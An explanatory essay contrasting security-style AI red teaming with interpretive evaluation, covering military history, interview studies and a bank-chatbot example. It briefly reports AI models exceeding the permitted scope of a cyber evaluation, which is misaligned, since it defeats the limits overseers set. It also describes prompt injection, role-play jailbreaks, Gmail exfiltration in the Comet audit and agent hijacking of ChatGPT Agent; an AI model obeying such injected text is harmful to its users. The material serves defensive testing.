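# Two Definitions of AI Red Teaming: Simulated Attack and Interpretive Evaluation

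## What red teaming meant before AI, and the two meanings it has now

In red teaming, an organisation appoints people to work against it and find its weaknesses before an enemy exploits them or they cause an accident. Armed forces developed the practice, computer-security specialists adopted it, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now use the name for two activities. In security-style red teaming, a tester plays an attacker who pursues a goal against the whole system. In interpretive evaluation, people prompt a system for responses, consider their effect on users, and judge them against a standard of acceptable behaviour.

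Suppose a bank puts a chatbot on its website. One team tries to make the chatbot reveal a stranger's account balance. Another team asks it about missed mortgage payments, as a frightened customer might, and judges whether the answers are accurate and decent. Both teams may call their work red teaming, so a customer who hears only that the bank "red-teamed" its chatbot cannot tell which kind of testing the bank did.

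### Enemies and critics

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) credits the US military with the term and connects the red to the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy in Cold War simulations. Both accounts can be true if the colour code is older than the English phrase. The 2024 paper also gives a much earlier precedent for the argumentative side of red teaming: the Devil's Advocate, an office the Catholic Church established in the thirteenth century to find weaknesses in a nominee's case for sainthood.

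By 2003, the US Department of Defense used the term "red team" both for groups that played the enemy and for groups that argued with their own side. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, lists surrogate adversaries, devil's advocates and sources of independent judgement as kinds of red team. In the board's view, all of them deliberately challenged the organisation that set them up. The surrogate adversaries included the Army's opposing force, a unit that fights as the enemy in training, and teams that broke into computer systems. The board cited a 1998 committee under Donald Rumsfeld as a devil's advocate. That committee examined the same data as the intelligence agencies and came to different conclusions about the ballistic-missile threat. The Air Force also had a standing programme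 called the Red Team, which assessed concepts and technology and did not act as a surrogate adversary.

Some of the work was hard to classify. From the early 1970s, analysts in a Navy programme looked for ways the Soviet Union might put American missile submarines at risk. They reasoned from physics and from what was operationally possible, and were not required to think like Soviet officers.

British usage leans further towards criticism. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) defines red teaming as the independent use of "structured, creative and critical thinking techniques" to help someone reach a better-informed decision or make a more robust product. It calls a group that impersonates an adversary a "red cell", and adds that people often confuse red cells with red teams. The critical kind of red teaming was in regular use. Modern Civil Service's *Skills, wargaming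 and red teaming* (2023) reported that SONAC, the defence ministry's office for net assessment and challenge, had run almost 40 formal red-team exercises in two and a half years, along with rapid ones to support decisions on subjects such as Ukraine. Under the handbook's definitions, someone who attacks a chatbot while playing a thief would belong to a red cell.

American officers have argued over the same boundary. Armed Forces Journal's *Don't box in the red team* (2012) warned that new joint doctrine might reduce red teaming to emulating and understanding the operating environment, and that independent red teams would then disappear. The Army founded a school in 2004 to teach planners to recognise bias and challenge assumptions. According to the defence-policy publication War on the Rocks, it closed in 2021 with no designated successor. The services still treat red teaming differently.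 *Maximize Your Returns*, an Army War College article, counts 61 mentions of it in one Marine Corps manual and two paragraphs on it in an Air Force publication, which describes red teams as representing the enemy.

The original military meaning therefore does little to settle which current meaning is right. But the older critical work is only a loose precedent for interpretive evaluation. A devil's advocate challenges the reasoning in a plan, usually before anyone carries it out, while an evaluator collects and judges a working product's outputs.

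### Penetration tests and red-team exercises

Computer security mainly adopted the practice of playing the enemy. Majumdar and colleagues date the first such red teams at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, to the 1980s, and note that similar groups were at first called "tiger teams".

In security, a red-team exercise differs from a penetration test, which is an authorised attempt to find and exploit weaknesses within an agreed scope. Critics of AI red teaming often merge the two when they define "real" red teaming. A shop owner who wants a penetration test might pay a locksmith to check every door and window and report which ones open. For a red-team exercise, the owner would hire someone to reach the safe by any permitted route, on a night when the guards do not expect it. This can reveal weaknesses that a test of the locks would miss, such as a guard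 who holds a door open for the intruder. The owner's letter of permission, which forbids breaking glass and says whom to telephone, corresponds to the rules of engagement, a written agreement on what testers may do, to which systems, and how they report.

The NSA made a similar distinction in the Defense Science Board's *The Cyber Operations Readiness Triad (CORT)* (2001), a paper on the agency's services to the military. At the lowest level, assessors review a customer's security policies, plans and procedures. The next level is a technical evaluation, close to a penetration test, which tries to "identify any and all vulnerabilities" whether or not a particular enemy would use them. At the highest level, a red team acts as an opposing force, sometimes without notice, to measure how well the customer protects its systems, detects an intrusion, responds and recovers. Each red team operation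 needed the Secretary of Defense's approval, and the agency planned only four major exercises for fiscal year 2000, rising to fourteen a year from 2004.

Later guidance keeps the distinction between penetration testing and red teaming but makes it less sharp. In a control text reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says that penetration testers also try to duplicate what adversaries do, within limits of time, resources and skill. Imitating an attacker therefore cannot distinguish the two. The companion text on red-team exercises, in ATO Pathways' *CA 8.2*, distinguishes them by realism and breadth. Much penetration testing may happen in a laboratory, whereas a red-team exercise can reflect real-world conditions. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) similarly extends red-team exercises to an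 organisation's policies, processes and defences as a whole. It also allows a penetration test to pursue a specific adversarial objective, so having a goal does not fully separate the two either.

Some exercises use adversary emulation, which means copying the goals, resources and methods of a specific kind of attacker. For example, an intruder testing a shop's security might first study the gang that robbed the jeweller next door, then copy its methods.

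### The name moves to AI

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) used the term in almost the same sense as security practitioners. It describes a red team that attacks an organisation's "systems and practices", with an optional blue team (the defenders, or the people who repair what the red team finds) responding, and recommends such exercises for AI. Five years later the phrase had a second popular meaning. At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers typed requests into large language models, the trained networks behind chatbots, and tried to make them misbehave. According to CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, the tasks ranged from getting a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem to getting it to reveal a fake credit card number. The event thus rewarded volunteers both for extracting the kind of data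 a thief would want and for producing errors that mostly harm whoever believes them.

CSET's account reports the objection that this sort of prompting is more like stress-testing software than like a cybersecurity red team. A later CSET piece (2025) describes a December 2024 workshop whose participants generally agreed that AI red teaming involves adversarial methods. A footnote adds that some red-teamers and researchers disagree, because the practice now includes safety work that doesn't emulate an adversary. *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of practice inside companies, finds that red teaming is increasingly hard to distinguish from algorithm auditing and content moderation. *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025) covers a different subject, the use of AI to attack ordinary computer systems.

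### Four questions that separate the two meanings

| | Security-style red teaming | Interpretive evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the tester stand in for? | A hostile attacker with a goal | Users of many kinds, including careless and provocative ones |
| What is under test? | The whole system, its defenders included | The system's responses and their likely effect on people |
| What counts as a finding? | A route to the attacker's goal, or an intrusion that nobody noticed | A response that falls short of a standard of acceptable behaviour |
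| What happens to the finding? | Defenders close the route and improve detection | The developer changes the model, its safeguards or the product, and sometimes the standard |

An attacker's role comes from a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, by what route, with what resources and to what end. The bank's might describe a fraudster who knows a customer's name and telephone number, has no password, and wants to move money. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) lists the threat model among the questions that organisers of an exercise should answer. Interpretive evaluation often has no defined attacker. According to Gillespie and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers once told several hundred crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly", which specified an outcome but no attacker. They also note that users may provoke a hateful or biased answer "intentionally or inadvertently".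 Someone who gets an insulting reply by accident has no hostile aim, and the tester who reproduces it is an adversary only in the weak sense of working against the product's intended use.

Red teaming can test a model, which is the trained network, or a system, which is the product around it, with its software, data, tools and users. In the bank's chatbot, the model writes the replies, while the system also includes the login page, the account database and the staff who take over difficult conversations. CSET (2025) observes that most red-teaming exercises examine a model in isolation. It notes that if an app passes data to and from a search engine, tests of the language model alone will not reveal failures that arise in the exchange. Majumdar and colleagues make the same criticism and propose separate red teaming for the model and the system. Both definitions of red teaming can apply to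 either one, since evaluators can study the answers of a finished product and an attacker can work on a bare model.

Findings are most disputed when they involve jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its developer's rules forbid. If the bank's chatbot refuses to write a fake letter from the bank, a user might ask for a scene in a play where a swindler reads such a letter aloud. A tester who tries this behaves like an attacker, but the result is text, and somebody still has to judge whether it is bad enough to matter. This mixture of attack and judgment probably explains much of the confusion between the two activities. Prompt injection is closer to conventional computer crime. The model follows instructions contained in material it reads as if its user or operator had given them. For example, a fraudster could hide an instruction in an invoice telling the chatbot to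 recommend a fake payment page, and an innocent customer could then upload the invoice to ask what it means.

A security finding usually goes to people who already agree that they should fix it. The NSA's red team reported weaknesses, along with specific countermeasures, directly to the customer. An outsider can use coordinated vulnerability disclosure, an agreed process for reporting a flaw to those who can fix it before it becomes public. An interpretive finding requires someone to decide first what is acceptable. Gillespie and colleagues describe AI red-teamers who had to write their own harm taxonomies, lists of the kinds of harm to look for, and companies that seldom explain how they decide what belongs on them. A bank, for example, can fix its login page without any view on how to talk to people in debt, but it needs such a view before it can fix a cold answer to a frightened customer.

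Neither kind of finding helps an organisation that overrules it. The Defense Science Board's 2003 report recalls the Japanese war game before the Battle of Midway in 1942, in which the presiding officer, Rear Admiral Ugaki, set aside umpires' rulings that went against his own side. When someone asked how the carrier force would react to enemy carriers on its flank, the answer was vague, and nobody prepared for that situation, which then occurred at Midway.

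### Three senses of testing user behaviour

People use the phrase "user behaviour" for three different subjects. This ambiguity makes the idea that security testers examine machines and interpretive evaluators examine people seem more plausible than it is.

Testers can only guess how ordinary people will use a system. A bank may discover, for example, that customers paste whole statements into its chatbot or ask it about divorce. CSET (2025) therefore suggests also running controlled releases with small groups of users, whose behaviour can then inform the red team.

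Another is how the system affects its users. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to ask at the design stage whether people will come to rely on a system too much. For example, a customer might trust the chatbot's estimate of a repayment and miss the actual repayment. Evaluators can judge from transcripts whether an answer could lead to this mistake, but they would have to follow customers to learn how many make it.

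Security testers have also long tested how staff or users behave when attacked. The NSA paper of 2001 quotes a draft military definition under which a red team uses "technical, and non-technical capabilities", and the NIST text on red-team exercises lists email, telephone calls, personal conversations and looking over someone's shoulder as means of attack. Majumdar and colleagues include phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up access) and impersonation in modern practice. A team that is not evaluating the chatbot's replies might therefore ring the bank's help desk, claim that the chatbot has locked a customer out, and record whether the clerk resets the password.

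## Who uses which definition

The main evidence that people define red teaming according to who employs them is weak. It comes from *Organization Matters*, for which Bixuan Ren, EunJeong Cheon and Jianghui Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. The paper contrasts contractors who attack clients' products, and mean security-style red teaming by the term, with staff who test their own company's product, and mean interpretive evaluation. But this contrast rests on three of the interviewees, and what they say about their daily work doesn't fit it well.

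### Contractors and company staff in China

The researchers recruited through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked participants to refer others. Every participant worked on or near the red teaming of large generative models, which could include moderating harmful content, and had handled harmful AI output directly. The researchers used the first two interviews to improve the questions. The other 15 interviews averaged 46 minutes and were with six technology-company employees, five university researchers, two people on government projects and two who worked for outside red-teaming firms. More than half of these 15 people had less than a year's experience. Two coders labelled transcript passages without a fixed scheme, discussed their disagreements, and sorted the resulting 266 codes into 31 categories.

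Study participants P7 and P8, who worked for the outside firms, saw the red-teamer as a stand-in for a malicious attacker. P7 described the job as "simulating adversarial hackers to discover the problems in networks or systems". According to the researchers, employees of technology companies saw red teaming as more interpretive, concerned with a system's responses and with human factors. One such employee, P9, said, "I'm here to test the systems and users", and explained that he evaluated "their reactions and defense measures".

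P9's remark only weakly supports an interpretive definition. Security red teams also test reactions and defences. The NSA's red team, for example, measured whether a customer could detect and recover from an intrusion. P9 then said he was not stealing information or doing anything illegal, so he may have been explaining why his work was legitimate rather than defining it.

The work itself looks even less divided. Both contractors dealt with content and its effect on people, and at least two company employees simulated attacks:

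| Participant | Position | Attacks on the system | Attention to content or users |
|---|---|---|---|
| P7 | Contractor | Looked for security flaws in networks and systems | Injected misinformation; described a survey of older users' trust |
| P8 | Contractor | Used a backdoor to pause weather sensors linked to the AI | Generated false reports of weather disasters |
| P9 | Technology-company employee | Simulated attack scenarios | Said he tested "the systems and users" |
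| P11 | Technology-company engineer, fashion | Simulated attacks and floods of users | Named the platform's consumers as the people she protected |

P7's firm also recruited aggressive users to work among its professional testers, treating them as potential attackers rather than as people whom a bad answer might hurt.

Five participants said that red teaming for generative AI emphasises catching harmful content in advance. Two worked for technology companies, two were university researchers, and one was an outside expert brought in by a government project, so the content-focused definition isn't specific to company staff.

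The interviews show that people with similar jobs in one country use the term for both activities, and that the same person may do both, but they can't show how common either meaning is. Referrals tend to bring in people who know each other. P7 and P8, for example, may have worked on the same project, since both talk about false weather alerts and about bosses who wanted the blue team to win. The researchers also turned away people whose red teaming did not concern harm to users, including two who tested AI systems for textile factories. This made sense for a study of harmful content, but it excluded people who might have given a purely technical definition.

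### How organisations narrow the work

The study has better evidence on how organisations limit red teaming, whichever kind they do. Testing tends to come late. Eleven participants said it began after developers had built the software, and four said it happened just before public release. Fixing a flaw in the basic design at that stage is expensive and causes delay, so managers have a reason to hope the team finds nothing serious. P7 recalled that on the fifth day of one test his boss hinted that they should let the blue team win, to avoid trouble later. In one government project he described, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers.

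P8's team went further than its client wanted. Managers first thought the fake disaster reports might work as social-media promotion, but as the implications of the attacks became clear, they grew furious and ordered the team to stop. The team could break into the back-end systems, and the defenders could not fix the weakness. These are one side's recollections, and the managers might describe the dispute differently. But deadline pressure is probably not unique to China. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a paper on a tool that gives red-teamers personas to work from, also describes industry red teaming as competing for time within release cycles.

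Other organisations limited what could count as harm. P13 received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and internet-monitoring firms, and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat any of them. P10's team of four divided up a keyword list for a system that writes comments on social-media posts, and discussed only its assigned keywords. A list makes judging quick and consistent because someone else has already decided what is unacceptable, but it misses harm expressed in ordinary words. For example, it wouldn't catch the bank's chatbot if it told a customer that a missed mortgage payment didn't matter.

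P3, who worked on AI-generated content for an e-commerce platform, described the incentive behind this sort of compliance. She expected regulators to pursue only the worst offender, so her company would "aim to be the second least" compliant on safety.

Testers' choice of attacks could also be narrow. P13's manager told them not to reuse strategies documented online, assuming engineers would already have fixed those. P5 thought red-teamers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model tended to look for bugs where the developers expected them.

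Few participants drew on research with users. When the researchers asked whom red teaming was meant to protect, P8 named people who easily believe others, P17 named teenagers whose psychological state might suffer, and P11 named only her platform's consumers. The lack of user research is a serious gap for interpretive evaluation because an answer that suits one group may harm another. P14, whose company was developing an AI therapy product, described how experts can miss such differences. Psychologists had supplied sound assessment scales, but users often felt confused or dissatisfied when an AI asked the questions.

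### Academic training as another explanation

A newer study, *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026), attributes differences in definition to academic training. It draws on interviews with 22 people who had made or reused red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts or conversations meant to provoke bad output. Twenty described red teaming as searching the enormous space of possible prompts for ones that make a model fail. They cared about attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have produced the forbidden result, and about how much of the space their prompts covered. The other two treated red teaming as detecting bad content, such as hate speech or self-contradiction, and scored results against labels fixed in advance.

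The researchers link the first view to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and the second to natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with text. Their figures fit this only loosely. Only four participants gave machine learning or reinforcement learning as their field, while 14 gave language models or NLP, so most of the people who described red teaming as a search had not named reinforcement learning.

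This sample can't be used to test the influence of employers either, because 15 participants were doctoral students and only three of the 16 industry practitioners the researchers invited agreed to take part. The researchers also excluded work centred on security exploits, which may help explain why neither view resembles security-style red teaming. An attacker needs only one working route, whereas people searching for failures want to find as many different failures as possible and may have no particular attacker in mind. Nineteen participants studied only single prompts and their replies, which leaves out attacks that build up over a conversation.

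P21, one of the two who spoke of detecting bad content, had collected posts from an online community whose members tried to "tame" a chatbot. P21 placed the work between hate-speech detection and jailbreak research, and said the team had framed it as red teaming because the users were attempting a jailbreak.

### How the name became attached to prompting

In an earlier study, *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski also chose the name "red teaming" after the fact. They interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. They began with the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked them to suggest others. The interviewees included a penetration tester, several professors, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. When asked what they called their activity, six said prompt engineering,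 four said red teaming and four said prompt injection. Others suggested gaming, hacking, alchemy or spellcasting.

Inie and colleagues chose the term "LLM red teaming" (LLM stands for large language model) because the activity tested limits, lacked malice, involved manual work, depended on a community, and required what they called an alchemist's mindset, a willingness to mix things and see what happens. Because they chose participants who prompted manually and shared their work openly, it is unsurprising that they found the activity manual and free of malice. They acknowledge a consensus that red teaming needs a target goal, but many of their interviewees were motivated by curiosity or play. One interviewee called manual AI red teaming "different in spirit from cybersecurity red teaming".

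CSET (2024) reported that by the 2024 DEF CON conference, "AI red-teaming" had widely become shorthand for testing a model by prompting it, at least among people who worked on AI. In most of its observers' conversations, people assumed this meaning, which implicitly put attacks on the model itself and the software around it in another category. Yet CSET thought most attendees with a cybersecurity background would still take "red-teaming" to mean breaking into networks. These are impressions from talks and conversations at one event, not counts, but they suggest that two groups at the same conference could use the word differently. CSET's own view was that the two kinds of testing need different expertise and cannot replace each other.

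The public challenge at that conference mixed the two approaches, using adversarial prompts for interpretive evaluation against a written standard. Participants tried to make a single model depart from its model card, a document that describes how the model and its safeguards should behave. The organisers chose the model card because no standard definition of a flaw existed. Participants had to show that a prompt was statistically likely to produce the bad output, and judges worked all weekend assessing reports by hand.

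Some security testers reject this usage. In *AI Red Teaming Explained by AI Red Teamers*, an article on the website of HackerOne, a company that sells security testing by outside hackers, Stephens defines AI red teaming as attacking real applications that contain AI components to find security weaknesses. He classes jailbreaks and tests of whether a model on its own will say bad things as AI safety research. His definition therefore covers getting the bank's chatbot to reveal a stranger's balance but not getting the bare model to produce an insult.

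Stephens, who runs a security consultancy, says that experts in the field agree on this definition, but the only one he names is a tester known as Rez0. He had also polled users of X on what the phrase meant, but he says the results were inconclusive. His article is best read as stating what one commercial community wants the term to mean. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) takes a related academic position, treating AI red teaming as a specialised development of cyber red teaming.

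NVIDIA's page *Defining LLM Red Teaming* keeps both uses and names each. It draws on interviews by Inie and colleagues, one of whom works for NVIDIA. Security red teaming covers attacks on confidentiality (reading secrets), integrity (tampering with data or functions) or availability (putting the system out of action). It typically requires people with a traditional security background. Content-based red teaming looks for output that breaks a "behavior contract", which may be a document such as a model card or an unwritten expectation. Judging those findings typically takes an ethics team, a legal team or similar specialists. NVIDIA advises people to specify which kind they mean, because different audiences make different assumptions.

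That advice would help the bank's customer, who could at least learn which team had tested the chatbot. But content-based red teaming is narrower than interpretive evaluation, because NVIDIA limits it to unwanted behaviour "under adversarial manipulation". The definition clearly covers a tester who tricks the chatbot into giving bad advice, but does not clearly cover one who gets the same advice by asking about missed payments as a frightened customer would. NVIDIA also defines red teaming as systematic testing, whereas the people Inie and colleagues interviewed worked by hand and often for fun. NVIDIA distributes garak, a program that checks a model for more than 120 categories of vulnerability, but considers human testers essential for finding new ones.

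### What organisations have done under the name

The disagreement over definitions matters more because published exercises differ widely. The 2024 survey *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* compared six of them: two by Anthropic, one each by Microsoft, OpenAI and DeepMind, and the 2023 event at DEF CON. They differed in their purpose, what they tested, who did the testing, what resources the testers had, and what happened to the results. One looked for risks to national security, while others looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Crowd participants spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, whereas two companies reported six or seven months of red teaming before release. Some early work that testers called red teaming was open-ended experimentation to learn what a model could do. Every exercise found problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model.

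The survey also sorted 104 research papers by the kind of risk they examined. Of these, 69 examined risks that people might define or weigh differently, such as hate speech. Only 19 dealt solely with results the researchers considered unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private information. Another 14 covered both kinds, and two started without a classification. At least two-thirds of the papers therefore depended on a judgement about what output is acceptable, even though many used an attacker's methods to obtain it. The figures are a rough guide to usage, since the researchers also searched for papers on jailbreaking.

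Three of the same researchers later contributed to *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which examined what organisers tell their testers. It reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 190 of them automated. It excluded red teaming in other fields, such as cybersecurity, so all the variation it found is within AI red teaming. The instructions differed along 13 dimensions, including length, time allowed and the expertise expected of testers. Some never stated what would count as a harmful response, while others set out categories with criteria for each. Two exercises that nominally test the same system for the same class of harm may have instructions with almost nothing in common.

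Organisers also instruct human and AI testers differently. Feffer and colleagues found that instructions for an AI tester typically open by assigning it a role and a goal, such as an expert red-teamer who must write jailbreak prompts, and often tell it that no ethical constraints apply. Instructions for people typically open with the objective of the exercise and frequently list prohibited actions. An automated tester may therefore act more like an attacker than human volunteers do, though its role still falls well short of a full threat model.

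Researchers have dealt with the breadth of red teaming in different ways. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red teaming, treats the activity as part of testing and evaluation and describes its main objective as a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface". That aim is closer to a penetration test's than to a red-team exercise's. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on attack success rates, criticizes the "overly broad sense" that the term has acquired and limits its detailed argument to jailbreaking.

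### Job advertisements and a survey

Employers use the red-team title for different jobs. OpenAI has advertised for a red-team specialist in cybersecurity to test indirect prompt injection and the hijacking of AI agents, which are systems that use tools or act on outside information. Relevant backgrounds include penetration testing and adversary simulation. The specialist has to explain findings to colleagues in security, policy and product, so even this security job involves people who decide how a product should behave.

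Claru, a small vendor, advertised for a part-time AI safety red-teamer with a background in security research, journalism or law. Applicants should be comfortable with sensitive content and able to spot loopholes in a policy document. The advertisement uses security terms and requires "vulnerability reports", but a journalist could do the job without ever having broken into a network. Two advertisements can illustrate the range of meanings, but they can't show which one employers use more often.

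Survey figures can introduce a third meaning, the use of AI as a tool for red teaming. SANS Institute's *SEC536*, a security-training course page, cites a 2026 survey of 536 cybersecurity and IT practitioners and reports that 61 per cent now use AI in red-team work. They may well be using it against ordinary computer systems, and Stephens expressly excludes that use from his definition. The percentage therefore doesn't measure how many organisations test their AI products, whether by simulated attack or by interpretive evaluation.

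## How a security-style exercise is run on an AI system

A simulated attack on an AI product follows much the same order as one on an ordinary computer network. The system's owner, which security testers call the host, agrees with the red team on what the team may attack. The team chooses the kind of attacker to imitate, maps the system, looks for weak points, tries to reach the attacker's goal, and reports what happened. The host then repairs what it can, and the team tests again. AI makes several of these steps harder because attackers can use ordinary language to get into the system, the same input can give different results, and some weaknesses have no known fix.

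### Scope and rules of engagement

The host should come to the first meeting knowing what it most wants to protect. *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, by Anusha Sinha, Keltin Grimes and colleagues, recommends that red teams estimate at this stage how much each AI asset is worth to the organisation and how likely an attacker is to exploit it. The bank might care more about protecting customers' balances and the power to move money than about preventing an embarrassing reply. The host and the red team then write the rules of engagement, which cover the scope, the threat model, the legal position, the actions the team must avoid, and the timetable for fixing flaws and publishing findings. The bank's rules could permit attacks on dummy accounts, forbid any transfer of real money, and name someone to telephone if the chatbot fails overnight.

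Sinha and colleagues divide the duties between the two sides:

| Host | Red team |
|---|---|
| Defines the scope, the threat profiles and their priority, and the reports or demonstrations it wants | Advises on the rules from past experience, puts the host's goals first, and follows the agreed rules and threat models |
| Gives good-faith testers reasonable legal protection, through research exemptions and bug bounties (payments for reported flaws) | Works in good faith and stays within the agreed limits |
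| Sets a disclosure policy and permits publication after a grace period | Communicates vulnerabilities as the policy requires |
| Settles who handles coordinated vulnerability disclosure, handles it if responsible, and keeps the team informed | Handles the disclosure if responsible, and otherwise considers asking about its progress |

Legal protection matters most to people who test without a contract. According to Sinha and colleagues, the usage policies of leading AI providers often don't protect good-faith security research, so an outsider may break a provider's terms simply by looking for a flaw.

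A host can also draw the scope too narrowly. If the bank allows attacks on the model but excludes the account database, the team may report that the chatbot resists manipulation even though a fraudster could reach the same balances another way. Hosts may narrow the scope to save money. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* puts the price at $25,000 for basic automated testing and up to $200,000 for a full-system assessment. Forrester sells advice on choosing these services, so its range is only a rough guide.

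Written rules also work only if the tester obeys them. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models and another laboratory's had sometimes gone beyond the permitted scope of a cyber evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI was running the models as attackers on controlled networks that imitated real ones. OpenAI promised clearer procedures for notifying others of incidents and escalating them. A red team that uses AI agents as testers probably needs technical barriers that confine them to the permitted targets, as well as a written agreement.

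### Choosing an attacker to imitate

For adversary emulation, the team writes a profile of the attacker's goals, resources and usual methods. The team can draw on threat intelligence, which is information about real attackers' recent activity, and on records of activity in the host's system. The bank's fraudster, who has no password, might try the help desk or send a customer a doctored invoice. He is unlikely to have the model's parameters, so the team can give low priority to attacks that require them.

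Microsoft's red team also works from an explicit threat model. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), the team uses one scheme to model both safety and security risks, and aims to emulate real-world attacks on complete products.

Sinha and colleagues complain that AI red teams often skip this work. Some attack only the model, some never say who the attacker is, and some imagine threats that intelligence about real attackers doesn't support. They also cite the criticism that jailbreak researchers fail to consider easier ways of getting the same content, such as a web search. If a tester spends a week persuading the bank's chatbot to write a phishing email, but a thief could find a good template in a minute, the tester has learned little about the bank's risk. Researchers can still reasonably study attacks that nobody has used yet, but a speculative profile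 is a poor guide to what a host should repair first.

Some profiles require knowledge that security testers don't have. Sinha and colleagues suggest consulting chemists or virologists about AI-assisted weapons, and psychologists or sociologists about harm to mental health. When an exercise covers harm to mental health, they also want red teams to protect their testers from disturbing content and provide recovery services.

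### Mapping the system

The team next records the system's parts and the paths data takes between them. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) gives a detailed example. The AI company Perplexity hired Trail of Bits, a security firm, to audit Comet before its launch. Comet is a web browser with a built-in AI assistant that can read the open page, consult the browsing history, and operate the browser much as a person would.

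The auditors divided Comet into two trust zones, or groups of components that share a level of trust. One was the user's computer, with its browser profiles, browsing data and cookies (small files that can keep a user logged in to a website). The other was Perplexity's servers, which ran the chat and agent sessions. The assistant's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching the history moved data between the zones. From this map, the auditors identified places where an attacker's text could reach the assistant and routes by which private data could leave.

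An AI system needs a wider map than ordinary software because almost anything a model reads can influence what it does. For the bank's chatbot, the map should include the box where customers type, uploaded invoices, and any web pages the chatbot consults. If the team forgets one of these sources, they probably won't test it, and readers of the final report may not be able to tell that it was missed.

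### Looking for weaknesses

The team uses the map to work out which routes an attacker might be able to use. Cyber red teams have mature collections of tools, such as Kali Linux and Metasploit, that automate many common tasks. They usually start with the easy flaws, as real attackers do. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues found that tools for red teaming AI were much less developed. Most were research code that few people maintained, and they focused on the model and ignored much of the software around it. Companies were developing commercial alternatives, but it was unclear how many organisations had adopted them.

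The choice of tools can also limit what the team finds. CSET gives the example of a red team that carries lockpicks into a bank. The lockpicks help test physical security, but they could make employees suspicious and spoil an attempt to deceive them in conversation. Similarly, a program that sends thousands of prompts to a chatbot may find many bad replies without testing whether a clerk will reset a password.

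Suspected weaknesses are harder to confirm by inspection in an AI system than in conventional software. Many conventional flaws come from an isolated mistake, such as a misconfigured access control, and a programmer can usually find it in the source code. An AI model may fail only in rare circumstances, and its developers may be unable to explain why. Components that are safe separately can also become unsafe together. For example, the bank's chatbot might handle uploaded documents safely until an engineer connects it to the payment system. The team therefore still has to try the routes on its list to find out which ones work.

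### Attempting the goal

Trail of Bits gave its attacker the goal of sending a user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server when the user asked Comet's assistant to summarise a web page. The auditors developed four prompt-injection techniques, each of which disguised the attacker's text as something the assistant should obey, such as a security measure or a request from the user. Every exploit they built with these techniques achieved the goal in tests in April 2025.

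The attacks used ordinary English, and small changes in wording could affect whether they worked. One exploit worked only because of an accidental mistake in its wording. When the auditors corrected the mistake, the assistant recognised the text as fraudulent. A conventional exploit can also depend on a single character, but an engineer can normally trace the reason through the program. Here the effect surprised the auditors, and they offered no explanation for it.

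The same wording can also succeed one day and fail the next. Sinha and colleagues recommend designing exercises to capture this kind of uncertainty, for example through randomised testing. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who stopped after ten attempts would therefore have about a 60 per cent chance of missing an attack that works one time in 20. A criminal who tried the same attack on 1,000 customers could expect about 50 successes. Real attempts may not be independent, but the calculation shows why a few failures are weak evidence of safety.

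### An engagement on ChatGPT Agent

An exercise in July 2025 shows why a team should be slow to dismiss a weakness that seems harmless. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with OpenAI to look for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer and use websites on a person's behalf. CAISI had early access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released product.

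OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, these could have let a sophisticated attacker take remote control of the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

CAISI first thought the product's other protections would stop attackers from exploiting the two software flaws. The testers then got around those protections by combining the flaws with agent hijacking, an attack that diverts an agent from its user's task to the attacker's. The combined attack succeeded about half the time. The testers used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* describes a group with the expertise in both machine learning and cybersecurity that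 this attack required.

CAISI reported the attacks immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. OpenAI did not describe the fix or mention a retest. It had an interest in presenting its response as quick and effective, although its account is frank about what an attacker could have done.

### Reporting and disclosure

A good report records what the attacker gained, under what conditions and how often, with enough evidence for the host to reproduce the attack. Sinha and colleagues treat reporting as joint work in which the red team demonstrates the vulnerability and argues fairly for its importance, and the host works with the team on a remedy. Microsoft separates the jobs more sharply. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* explains that the company's red team identifies risks and its product teams develop the mitigations. This frees the testers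 to keep attacking, but a product team that misunderstands an attack may block one version of it without fixing the cause.

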